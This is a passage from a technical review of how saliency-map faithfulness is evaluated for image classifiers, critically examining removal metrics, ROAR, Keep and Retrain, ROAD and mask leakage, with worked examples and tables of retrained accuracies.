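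The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans and caught 53% of the malignant ones. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a map should reflect the model however bad the model is. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that their ranking of methods would hold for a stronger model, which they leave open. A stronger classifier might rely on small lesions, while a weak one might rely on features spread across the whole breast, and different methods might suit each.

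### Scoring deliberately bad maps

Another way to check a metric is to test it on a map that should rank low. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compared nine real methods with three such dummies, which were random values, an edge detector and a smooth blob in the middle of the image. It tested six faithfulness metrics on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. No metric consistently ranked all three dummies low across the networks and datasets. Two removal metrics ranked the random map well on the ResNet-50 network, and another metric ranked the central blob first on one dataset and last on the other.

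The blob is a somewhat unfair test of the metrics. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a blob there may cover much of what the network uses. That makes it partly right even though it was made without using the network, and a removal metric can't lower its score for that. The random map's success is stronger evidence against the metrics, unless the real maps were no better than chance. It may have succeeded because scattered black pixels disrupt the network more than a solid patch does.

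In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) added increasing amounts of random noise to an attribution method's maps. Each version should be worse than the one before, so the correct ranking was known in advance. They report that a plain removal metric sometimes scored completely random maps above maps that matched the known answer. The design assumes that the original maps are good, since adding noise to a wrong map might not make it worse.

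More recent papers run such checks routinely. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) measures how often a metric scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one, and extends this test to written explanations by editing the model. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a metric that turns each explanation into a predictor of the model's output. Before comparing methods, the paper tests the metric on explanations whose values have been scrambled. These generally predicted worse than guessing the model's average output every time. For LIME, a method that fits a simple model around each prediction, the scrambled explanations scored close to that guess, because LIME's values are small and scrambling them does little harm. The metric therefore responds to the content of an explanation. But scrambled explanations are easy to tell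 from real ones, so this test doesn't show that the metric can rank two reasonable maps correctly.

### Broken metrics or different questions

Some of the disagreement would remain even if every metric worked perfectly. Suppose a model computes 2a + 5b, where a is 10 and b is 1. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 20, and setting b to zero lowers it by 5. But the same small amount of noise changes the output more when added to b than when added to a. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models like this one, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients are among the best methods when the replacement is zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best when the test adds uniform noise. Neither ranking is a mistake, because setting an input to zero tests its whole contribution, while adding noise tests how sensitive the output is to it.

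Shanklin and colleagues list choices that the definition of faithfulness leaves open, including which altered inputs to compare with the original and what change in the output should count in the map's favour. The purpose of the explanation can settle some of these. For example, US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examined a bank's proposed procedure for choosing those reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices but left others unresolved.

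Differences in what the metrics measure can't explain all the disagreement, though. Attribution methods that did worse than random removal under harsh replacements did better than it under gentler ones. On the breast scans, black patches almost hid a difference that attention masking made obvious. These look like failures of the test, because the model was reacting more to the damage to the input than to the missing evidence.

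Agreement can also mislead. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 methods using 11 replacements and found that insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything the network had seen in training. The insertion metric may be stable because it gives high scores to whatever makes the image recognisable to the network soonest, in which case it would be reliable but not necessarily valid.

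Researchers can also choose settings that favor a particular method. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly innocent changes to a metric's settings can greatly change the results, and suggests ranking methods across many settings. That makes cherry-picking harder, but it also combines settings that measure different kinds of importance with settings that only make the network's outputs unreliable. It would be better to decide what "important" should mean for the task, choose how to replace removed features accordingly before seeing any scores, and check that random maps score worse than the methods being tested.

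## Removing pixels and retraining the model

The distribution-shift objection to removal metrics is that the network learned from intact images but is tested on images with pixels removed, so its accuracy can collapse even if the missing pixels were unimportant.

A less disruptive replacement value reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Grey, for instance, is neutral only if the training images contained similar grey pixels and the network learned that they are unrelated to the class.

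Statisticians have the same complaint about permutation importance, which shuffles one column of a data table and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Shuffling the heights in a table of heights and weights can produce a two-metre adult who weighs 20 kilograms, and the model then has to extrapolate. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) calls such methods flawed and proposes restricted alternatives. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) offers another remedy; according to its subtitle, variable importance "requires at least one more model". For images, that means training a second network on pictures with pixels removed.

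### How ROAR works

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, introduced a test of this kind called ROAR, short for Remove and Retrain. The fuller version is their 2019 conference paper, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The test runs as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Compute a saliency map for every image, in the training set as well as the test set, and rank the pixels by their scores.
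3. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the mean colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
4. Train a new network from scratch on each modified training set, and measure its accuracy on the test set modified in the same way.
5. Repeat the training five times for each copy and average the results.

The replacement colour appears throughout the new network's training, so the network can learn to ignore it. Any remaining fall in accuracy should come from missing information. Lower accuracy gives the attribution method a better score.

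Hooker and colleagues compared every attribution method with a random ranking of pixels and an edge detector. Attribution methods have access to the trained weights, so they ought to beat both.

They also ran the reverse test, Keep and Retrain, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. Here, higher accuracy after retraining indicates a better ranking.

### An example with a known answer

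To show why retraining matters, Hooker and colleagues made an artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the class. They then tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 (75% of the features) were gone, so ROAR correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

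The example isn't clear-cut, because the model was linear and deleting a feature can't affect such a model if the feature has zero weight. If deleting the uninformative features lowered accuracy, the original model was probably using them.

A feature that is unrelated to the class can still be useful to a model. Suppose the features are A = s + n, B = 2s + n and C = n, where s is a signal that determines the class and n is noise. A model that computes (B − C)/2 gets s exactly. C doesn't predict the class by itself, but this model uses it to cancel the noise. If C is set to zero, the output becomes s + n/2, and the model makes mistakes. A new model trained without C can still be perfectly accurate by computing B − A, which also equals s.

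ROAR would therefore rate C as unimportant. This is correct for the data, since the class can be predicted without C, but wrong for the first model, which relied on C.

### The experiment on photographs

In the main experiment, Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, and on two smaller datasets, Birdsnap and Food 101. They tested 18 estimators, including several variants of each basic method. This required 540 modified datasets and 2,700 trained networks, five for each dataset.

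Hooker and colleagues tested a network that was 76.68% accurate on intact ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels without retraining, accuracy fell to about 0.5%. After retraining on such images, it was 63.53%. A scattered tenth of the pixels is evidently enough for a network to recognise most photographs, presumably because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Retraining therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy, and a removal metric that attributes the whole drop to lost information greatly underestimates how much the images still contain.

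The table gives ImageNet accuracy after retraining, in per cent. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were applied to the plain gradient here.

| Ranking | Top 10% removed | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Edge detector | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Plain gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 | 70.38 |
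| Guided Backprop | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 | 53.38 |

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than random removal in almost every comparison. The exception was Guided Backprop with 10% of pixels removed, which narrowly beat random removal on all three datasets. The three methods also did worse than the edge detector in most comparisons.

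SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better, but ordinary SmoothGrad did not. On Food 101, where clean accuracy was 84.54%, removing 90% of the pixels by SmoothGrad's ranking lowered accuracy only to 83.14%. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, lowered it to 8.34%. The two methods use the same gradients, so the difference comes from the squaring.

Keep and Retrain nearly reversed ROAR's ranking of the methods. Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients clearly beat random selection, while VarGrad fell well below it. Hooker and colleagues preferred ROAR because the Keep and Retrain scores were too close together to separate the methods well. It is still awkward that a method can be the best in one test and the worst in the other.

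### Why signed maps may have lost to random removal

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced the surprising result on smaller datasets. With 90% of the pixels removed from MNIST digits, a retrained network was 97.02% accurate when the pixels to remove were selected using Integrated Gradients and 78.62% accurate when they were selected at random. The researchers attribute much of this to negative scores.

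Suppose a dataset contains only 1s and 7s, and every digit includes the same vertical stroke. A classifier may treat the stroke as evidence for "1". A signed map then gives the stroke positive values in pictures of 1s and negative values in pictures of 7s. Removing the highest-scoring pixels deletes the stroke from the 1s but leaves it in the 7s. The stroke, which didn't originally distinguish the digits, now appears only in 7s, so a new network trained on the altered pictures can reach perfect accuracy by detecting it. The map therefore gets the worst possible score, even though it may have described the original classifier correctly.

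Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two classes share a feature that is stronger evidence for one of them, removing the highest-scoring pixels can make the feature more informative about the other class than it was before.

Hooker and colleagues' results fit this account. On Food 101, a network trained on only the top 10% of pixels in SmoothGrad's ranking reached 83.30% accuracy, and one trained on only the bottom 10% reached 83.14%, while a random 10% gave about 68%. Both ends of the ranking were informative, which makes sense if the bottom consists of pixels with large negative values. Squaring makes those values positive and moves the pixels to the top, where ROAR removes them. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a single map, without any averaging, made the basic methods slightly better than random. They suggested that negative values may matter as much as positive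 ones.

But the sign can't be the whole explanation, because squaring alone brought only small gains. Most of SmoothGrad-Squared's advantage appeared when Hooker and colleagues also averaged over noisy copies of the image. Averaging changes the shape of the removed area, and smoother shapes tend to do better on ROAR.

Cai and colleagues also describe how a pixel that supports a class can get a negative score. Networks usually end with a softmax, which converts the raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a pixel raises the raw score for "husky" a little and the scores for rival breeds a lot, the probability of "husky" falls. This explanation is correct, but it doesn't apply to the negative values in Hooker and colleagues' study, because they computed their maps from the raw scores.

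Cai and colleagues' main remedy is to return to Keep and Retrain. They argue that it seemed a poor test in the original study because the comparison mixed signed and squared maps, which exaggerated how well ROAR distinguished methods. When they kept the top 10% of pixels on STL10, a dataset of small photographs, Integrated Gradients gave 71.99%, SmoothGrad 62.71%, the plain gradient 60.42% and random selection 60.19%.

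They count it in the test's favour that Integrated Gradients came first, as they expected from theory. This is a weak argument, because the test is meant to find out whether the method that theory favours is faithful. Their replacement value was also the baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which gives that method an advantage. But a related test contradicted their expectations on a larger network, the Swin transformer, where Integrated Gradients was nearly indistinguishable from random.

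### Redundant features

Even without negative scores, ROAR can penalise a correct map if the data contain the same information twice. Suppose an input has four features. Two are identical copies of the class label, two are noise, and the model uses only the first copy. A faithful map ranks that copy first and gives the other three features a score of zero. If the unused copy is removed last, retrained models stay 100% accurate until every feature is gone. If features are removed in random order instead, both copies are gone after three removals half the time, so with two equally common classes the average accuracy at that point is 75%, and ROAR rates the random order above the faithful map.

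Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this problem for decision stumps, very simple models that ignore most of their inputs. They wrote that researchers would have to recompute the importance scores after each retraining, as Madsen and colleagues later did for text. But Hooker and colleagues thought ROAR remained valid for deep networks, because these let every feature contribute to a prediction.

That reply is mistaken because a network may not use all the information it could use. Every pixel can affect the output of the deep network that classifies wolves, yet its predictions depend on the snow in the background. If researchers delete the snow from every training picture and retrain, the new network can learn to recognise wolves by their ears and muzzles. Accuracy then hardly falls, so ROAR gives a bad score to a saliency map that correctly showed the original network's reliance on snow.

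One of the paper's reviewers raised this case, asking Hooker and colleagues to consider a network that uses only decoy pixels planted in the corners of digit images. The reviewer asked whether ROAR would score a map that correctly highlights the corners lower than one that also highlights the digit. It would, at least if the digits are legible. This matters because finding such shortcuts is one of the main reasons for making saliency maps.

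Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that ROAR can't tell a meaningless map from one that highlights redundant features. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) notes, however, that Hooker's team didn't observe such a case in practice. It would have been hard to observe one, since nobody knew which features their networks used.

Comparing each method with random removal at several levels of removal partly protects against errors caused by redundancy. Random removal also leaves redundant information behind, so redundancy shared by all parts of an image affects both the method and the baseline. The comparison doesn't help when the redundancy is between particular features, such as the snow and the wolf.

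### Which model the score describes

A saliency map explains one trained network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of other networks, retrained on images with pixels removed. The same reviewer pointed out that the paper had not made clear what the test was meant to measure. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) makes the stronger claim that, after retraining, researchers can no longer comment on the model people actually use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, adds that the score doesn't assess the explanation of any individual input.

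These objections seem right, and they apply equally to Keep and Retrain. Retraining reduces the effect of image damage on the results, but it tests a different model from the original. Hooker and colleagues thought retraining was necessary, and they also have a point, since without it no one can tell whether accuracy fell because the method identified informative pixels or because the images were damaged.

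A compromise is to change the network as little as possible. Cai and colleagues adjusted only the last layer of the original network, leaving the layers that extract visual features unchanged. When they kept the 10% of pixels in CIFAR-10 images that Integrated Gradients ranked highest and replaced the rest, accuracy was 31.57%, compared with 19.12% when they kept random pixels. But when they removed the 90% of pixels with the largest absolute attribution values, none of the three methods lowered accuracy more than random removal did, with accuracies from 19.65% to 20.30%. The adjusted network is closer than a fully retrained one to the network being explained, but it recovers less of the accuracy lost to pixel removal, so part of the distribution-shift problem returns.

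Adjusting only the last layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, was also about 100 times faster than full retraining. ROAR takes a lot of computation, partly to train the networks and partly to compute maps for the whole training set, which other removal metrics don't need. *H-Sets* (2026), which presents a method for finding groups of interacting pixels, cites this computation as the reason for choosing a test without retraining.

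Another way to save effort is to train a single extra network on randomly masked images and evaluate every method with it. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes one such test, EVAL-X, which hides each pixel with 50% probability during training. Zheng and colleagues instead fine-tune the original network on images with random gaps, then limit how much the test removes so that the gaps stay within the range used in training. Because the training gaps don't depend on the maps, no method can pass information to the network through them.

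### What reviewers doubted and what later tests found

The conference accepted the 2019 paper after a discussion that its area chair called extensive and controversial. The chair was surprised that Hooker and colleagues hadn't mentioned recursive feature elimination, an older procedure that repeatedly trains a model and discards features. One reviewer said the paper used ROAR to evaluate attribution methods but didn't really evaluate ROAR. Another was troubled that most methods scored about the same. On ImageNet, the best and worst of the three basic methods were less than four percentage points apart with 90% of pixels removed.

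The reviewers also wanted the comparison to include a coarse method such as Grad-CAM, because they suspected that ROAR results might depend on a map's style. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 with several more methods. For Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM was among the best methods and slightly ahead of the paper's own, but smoothing the maps from the paper's method closed the gap. These results make the reviewers' suspicion reasonable, although a coarse map could also do well because it covers the evidence.

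Retraining doesn't fully remove the effect of deleting pixels either. Each attribution method produces its own pattern of removed pixels, called the mask, and a new network can learn from the mask as well as from the pixels that remain. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) emphasises that the information in the mask is separate from the information in the pixel values.

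### What a fall in accuracy shows

If accuracy stays high after retraining, the modified images still contain enough information to predict the class. The map may have missed the pixels the original model relied on, or it may have identified them while the remaining pixels carried similar information. Negative scores and the pattern of removed pixels can also keep accuracy high. The poor ROAR scores of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop therefore show that removing their top-scoring pixels is a bad way to erase class information from a dataset. They don't show that the maps are unfaithful, so it is a mistake to cite the study as proof that these methods are no better than guessing.

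A fall in accuracy is more informative. If the original network's predictions had depended only on the remaining pixels, it would have been as accurate on the damaged images as on the intact ones, and a new network of the same design should have been able to match it. So if retraining reaches only 11%, the original network, with 76.68% accuracy, must have used some of the missing pixels. This assumes that retraining finds a solution about as good as the best one available, which seems likely for a standard network trained five times.

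The drop in accuracy is good evidence that some of the removed pixels mattered, but this is a weak conclusion when 90% of the image is missing. Even removing pixels at random lowered accuracy. The drop doesn't show which of the missing pixels the network used, or whether the map ranked them correctly.

A larger fall in accuracy for one map than another also doesn't show that the first map is more faithful. Song and colleagues prove this with inputs that consist of two coin flips, where the class is the result of the first. Suppose one map ranks the first coin top for some models and the second coin top for others, while another map ranks the first coin top for every model. With the second map, removing the top half of the features always destroys the information about the class, so it gets a better ROAR score, even though it contains no information about any model. In their experiments on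 photographs, just blurring existing maps usually improved the scores too.

Researchers still use ROAR to argue for new methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its maps caused the sharpest fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10, to about 30% with half of the pixels removed. It concludes that the method most accurately identifies the discriminative features "essential for the model's decision-making process". The result is good evidence that those pixels help distinguish the classes, but the ranking of methods could have been the same if the explained model had relied on something else.

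## How the shape of the removed area distorts the score

Suppose a network is trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good saliency map highlights the object, so ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, replaces it with a flat patch of the mean colour. A network trained on these altered pictures can still classify every one correctly from the position of the patch. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives the map the worst possible score even though the map correctly highlighted the object.

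Yao Rong, Tobias Leemann and colleagues give this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* and call the problem "class information leakage". The pattern of removed pixels, or mask, contains information about the class that the retrained network can use.

When the least relevant pixels are removed first (LeRF), the same leak raises a map's score instead of lowering it. A useless map might always rank the top of the picture lowest for one class and the bottom lowest for the other. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels then blanks out the top of every picture in the first class and the bottom of every picture in the second. A retrained network can classify these pictures perfectly from the position of the blank area. High accuracy is good under LeRF, so the useless map gets the best possible score. Leakage might therefore explain why the two removal orders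 so often rank attribution methods differently.

Some attribution methods can leak the label even more directly, because they train a separate network to select the important features, and this network can learn to encode the label in its selection. It might mark the top left corner for every cat and the bottom right corner for every dog. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that two such methods, L2X and INVASE, can put the label into the shape of the explanation instead of the highlighted values.

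A network may respond to the shape of a gap even without retraining. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the outline of a removed object is a useful clue to its class. For example, a gap left by removing sunglasses still has the shape of sunglasses. Cutting out a rectangle instead may not help, because the network might associate rectangles with boxes or crates.

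### How the leak enters the score

Rong and colleagues analyse the leak using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit. If objects are equally often on the left and the right, there is one bit of uncertainty about the class before anyone sees the picture. A picture that settles the question provides one bit of information, and a picture that gives no clue provides none. In symbols, the mutual information between a picture x and the class C is

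I(x; C) = H(C) − H(C | x)

where H(C) is the uncertainty about the class beforehand and H(C | x) is the average uncertainty left after seeing the picture.

Mutual information limits a classifier's accuracy but doesn't determine it exactly. With two equally common classes and half a bit of information, the best possible classifier is between 75% and about 89% accurate. Rong and colleagues therefore use mutual information as a proxy for the accuracy a retrained network can reach.

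They then split the result of a retraining test into three terms. Here M is the mask and x′ is the picture after the gaps have new values:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

evaluation outcome = feature information + mask information − mitigator

- Feature information is what the altered picture tells us about the class if we already know the mask. This is what the test should measure.
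- Mask information is what the mask tells us about the class by itself.
- The mitigator is what the mask would still tell us about the class after we had seen the altered picture.

The left-or-right task shows how the terms interact. Suppose the background is the same everywhere and the map covers the object exactly. The table compares two ways of filling the gap left by removing the object, one with an obvious flat colour and the other with a repair that leaves no visible trace of the gap.

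| Replacement | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Evaluation outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious flat colour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Invisible repair | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

With the flat colour, the altered picture already shows the mask, so knowing the mask adds no information and the mitigator is zero. The full bit of mask information therefore enters the score. With an invisible repair, the altered picture gives no clue to the class, and the mitigator cancels the mask information. The same map gets the worst possible score with the flat colour and the best possible score with the invisible repair.

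The solution is to hide the mask from the network being tested. Removing the information from the mask itself would be a mistake, because a map that shows where the object is must depend on the object's location, and in this task the location is the class.

### How much real masks reveal

Rong and colleagues measured how much the shape of the removed area reveals about an image's class, using the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They tested eight methods, consisting of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each alone and combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad. They then trained a network on only the masks, which mark the pixels a method would remove but contain none of the pixel values. On masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, this network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on full images.

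In another test, a small network with three convolutional layers recovered the mask from pictures whose gaps had been filled with the mean colour, identifying the replaced pixels almost without error. The mitigator must therefore have been close to zero.

Rong and colleagues conclude that the pixel values "do not play an important role in the evaluation", which overstates the result. The experiment shows that a network could get most of its accuracy from the masks, but not that the retrained networks did. The remaining pixels also contained plenty of information about the class. To find out how much the leak contributed, we need to see how accuracy changes when the mask is hard to detect.

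### ROAD: filling gaps from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues hide the mask by estimating each missing pixel from the eight pixels around it, a method they call noisy linear imputation. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal neighbours each have 1/12, so the weights add up to 1. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the estimate is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5.

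Often some of the neighbours are missing too, so the method writes one equation for each missing pixel and solves all the equations together. It then adds a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network can't detect the replaced pixels as exact averages of their neighbours. The small network that had easily identified the mean-coloured pixels made many more mistakes on pixels filled in this way.

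The next table shows the effect on Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad when the most relevant pixels are removed first (MoRF). The numbers are CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent. The original network was 84.5% accurate on intact images.

| Replacement | Retraining | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | Yes (ROAR) | 74.94 | 74.95 | 65.18 |
| Mean colour | No | 44.06 | 14.67 | 10.90 |
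| Neighbours plus noise | Yes | 69.72 | 67.52 | 60.37 |
| Neighbours plus noise | No (ROAD) | 67.66 | 45.63 | 24.55 |

In the ROAR row, removing half of the pixels hurt accuracy no more than removing a tenth, as we would expect if the network were getting information from the mask. But when the researchers made the mask harder to see, the retrained network's accuracy fell by only 5 to 8 percentage points, so most of its accuracy evidently didn't depend on the mask being clearly visible.

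Even so, this changed the ranking. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad came last among the four variants of Integrated Gradients under ROAR, but first with the new replacement values. With the new values, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had clearly performed best in Hooker and colleagues' original study, came third and fourth. The advantage of squaring the gradients may therefore depend on how the test fills in the removed pixels, at least on these small images.

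The two removal orders also produced much more similar rankings. Rong and colleagues ranked all eight methods under each order and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The correlation rose from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it.

Retraining made little difference to the rankings once the gaps were harder to see. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining was 0.84 under MoRF and 0.94 under LeRF, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 when the replacement was the mean colour. Rong and colleagues therefore recommend skipping the retraining, and call the resulting test ROAD, for Remove and Debias. Evaluating Integrated Gradients took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

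Skipping retraining has another advantage, which seems more important than speed: ROAD tests the network that the map is meant to explain.

But some distribution shift remains. With 10% of the pixels replaced, retraining the network on the altered images improved accuracy by only about 2 points, so the shift had little effect. The improvement was 22 points with 50% replaced and 36 points with 90% replaced. ROAD is therefore easier to trust when it removes only a small part of the image.

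### Doubts about the explanation

Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may cause much of the disagreement between removal orders, but some of their results don't fit this explanation well.

Agreement improved by about the same amount without retraining. A network never trained on masked images cannot have learned which masks go with which classes. It might still recognise a familiar outline, but a smaller distribution shift is a more natural explanation for most of the improvement, because pixels that resemble their neighbours disrupt an ordinary network less than large numbers of mean-coloured pixels do.

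Rong and colleagues also filled the gaps with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model trained to produce realistic images. This hid the mask even better. The correlation between the two removal orders was 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without it, although they should have agreed at least as well as before if leakage were the main problem. The GAN may have caused new problems, since it sometimes added false details, such as new patterns on a dog's body, and produced artefacts when most of the image was missing. Still, hiding the mask isn't enough to make the removal orders agree.

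The results were also weaker on Food-101, a collection of larger photographs. With retraining, neighbour-based filling raised the correlation between the removal orders from −0.26 to 0.26. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, it lowered the correlation from 0.32 to −0.03, so ROAD's two rankings were essentially unrelated. Rong and colleagues call the decrease slight and note that the methods' curves were often so close that small differences could change the ranking. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means ROAD couldn't reliably separate those methods.

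The correlation between rankings with and without retraining stayed high on Food-101, at 0.81 for both removal orders. The evidence for skipping retraining is therefore stronger than the evidence that ROAD gives consistent rankings.

Cai and colleagues object to ROAD's replacement values. Many attribution methods define importance relative to a baseline, such as the black image often used with Integrated Gradients. ROAD instead measures the effect of making some pixels more like their neighbours. A white pixel in the middle of a white wall may be important compared with black, but replacing it with an average of its neighbours changes almost nothing.

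This is a fair objection to treating ROAD as a neutral test. Using each method's own baseline wouldn't be neutral either, because the methods would then be scored on different tests.

### Blurring a map improves its score

The shape of the removed area still affects the score when the mask is hidden. Song and colleagues demonstrate this by blurring saliency maps before testing them. Their argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory by which processing a signal can't add information about its source. Blurring a saliency map without looking at the model again therefore can't add information about the model.

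The example of the two coin flips, in which the first flip determines the class, shows how such processing can still improve a ROAR score. Suppose the map ranks the first flip top for half of the models and the second flip top for the rest. Retrained accuracy is 50% when ROAR removes the first flip and 100% when it removes the second, so the average is 75%. Replacing every map with one that ranks the first flip top lowers the average to 50%. This counts as a better score, although the new map has lost the one bit of information about the model that the original contained.

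Song and colleagues tested two less drastic forms of processing on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers, and the bird photographs in CUB-200. They removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Neither form of processing uses the image or the model. A Gaussian blur replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, and max-pooling replaces each score with the highest score nearby.

Both forms of processing generally improved the ROAR scores, most of all on the bird photographs, and the ROAD scores showed the same pattern. The results were inconclusive only for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already so coarse that further smoothing changes them little.

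The smoothness of the unprocessed maps also predicted their scores. Song and colleagues measured how much the values of neighbouring pixels differed in each map. This measure accounted for 83% to 96% of the variation in retrained accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

The theorem doesn't show that the blurred maps were less faithful, because it is about information, and a map can lose information while becoming more accurate. Suppose a model uses only the first two of four pixels in a row, and a noisy map scores the pixels 6, 1, 2 and 0, wrongly ranking the third above the second. Averaging each score with those of its immediate neighbours adds no information about the model, but it gives 3.5, 3, 1 and 1, which puts the two correct pixels first.

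Processing that loses no information can also make a map less faithful. Inverting a map's scores, so that the highest becomes the lowest, preserves all its information because the inversion can be undone. But if the original ranking was correct, the new one is as wrong as possible. A good test of faithfulness should therefore sometimes score a map higher after processing that loses information, and lower after processing that loses none.

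Song and colleagues conclude in the abstract of their paper's 2026 version that a better ROAR ranking is not by itself evidence that a map carries more information about the model. They are right, but whether ROAR's higher ranking of blurred maps is also a mistake depends on why those maps do better.

### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

One reason is unrelated to the model. Song and colleagues compared removing randomly scattered pixels from the bird photographs with removing a single randomly placed rectangle of the same total area. The table gives accuracy after retraining, in per cent.

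| Pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One random block | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

Removing a block of 10% of the pixels hurt accuracy more than removing 70% at random. With 90% removed, the difference in accuracy was more than 56 points. Neither kind of mask contains any information about the model, so ROAR can give very different scores to two equally uninformative maps.

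Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can often estimate a missing pixel from those around it. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones. A scattered mask leaves most of a missing pixel's neighbours in place, while a block removes neighbouring pixels together.

Blurring may have improved the maps' scores only because it joins scattered highlights into larger patches. Removing larger patches destroys more of the image, whether or not the map describes the model well. Alternatively, the test may have underrated the sharp maps because, even if they marked the right pixels, removing those pixels didn't remove the information in them. Blurring would then have helped by making the removal more complete.

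The comparison of scattered pixels and blocks supports both readings, since it shows that clumping improves the score of an uninformative map and that removing scattered pixels is a poor way to erase information. It can't show whether any particular blurred map is more faithful than the sharp one. On either reading, researchers shouldn't attribute the whole difference between a sharp map's score and a smooth map's score to faithfulness.

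ROAD can't solve this problem, and its way of filling gaps may even make it worse. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so estimating removed pixels from their neighbours makes the replacement hard to detect. But if a map selects isolated pixels, the same similarity lets ROAD restore much of what it has just removed, which makes the removal ineffective. If the map selects a solid block instead, ROAD can only fill the middle with a smooth gradient.

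Zheng and colleagues' fine-tuning method could have a similar weakness, because it removes only a random sample of the top-ranked features during the test. If those features are single pixels, the removed pixels will often have intact neighbours. Removing patches instead would reduce the problem.

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* argues that deleting whole pixels one at a time distorts the score. A network may be able to tell two classes apart as long as one informative pixel remains, so accuracy falls only when all of them have been removed. Suppose two pictures differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second. A map that scores these pixels 1 and 2 gets the same result as a map that scores them 2 and 1, because accuracy falls only after the test has removed both pixels.

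GOAR instead subtracts the map from the image, a little at a time. A retrained network can learn to recognise the subtracted pattern, which creates a new leak, so GOAR uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make the result look natural again. Cai and colleagues object that the experimenter then loses precise control over what changes in the image. This objection is reasonable, because a drop in accuracy might come from something the generator added or erased.

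A simpler improvement would be a fairer random baseline. ROAR compares each map with scattered random pixels, which a smooth map can beat just by being smooth. The baseline could instead have the same shape as the map but no connection to the image, such as the map of another photograph chosen at random. Song and colleagues recommend reporting measures such as smoothness alongside the scores, which would at least let readers see when smoothness might explain a ranking.

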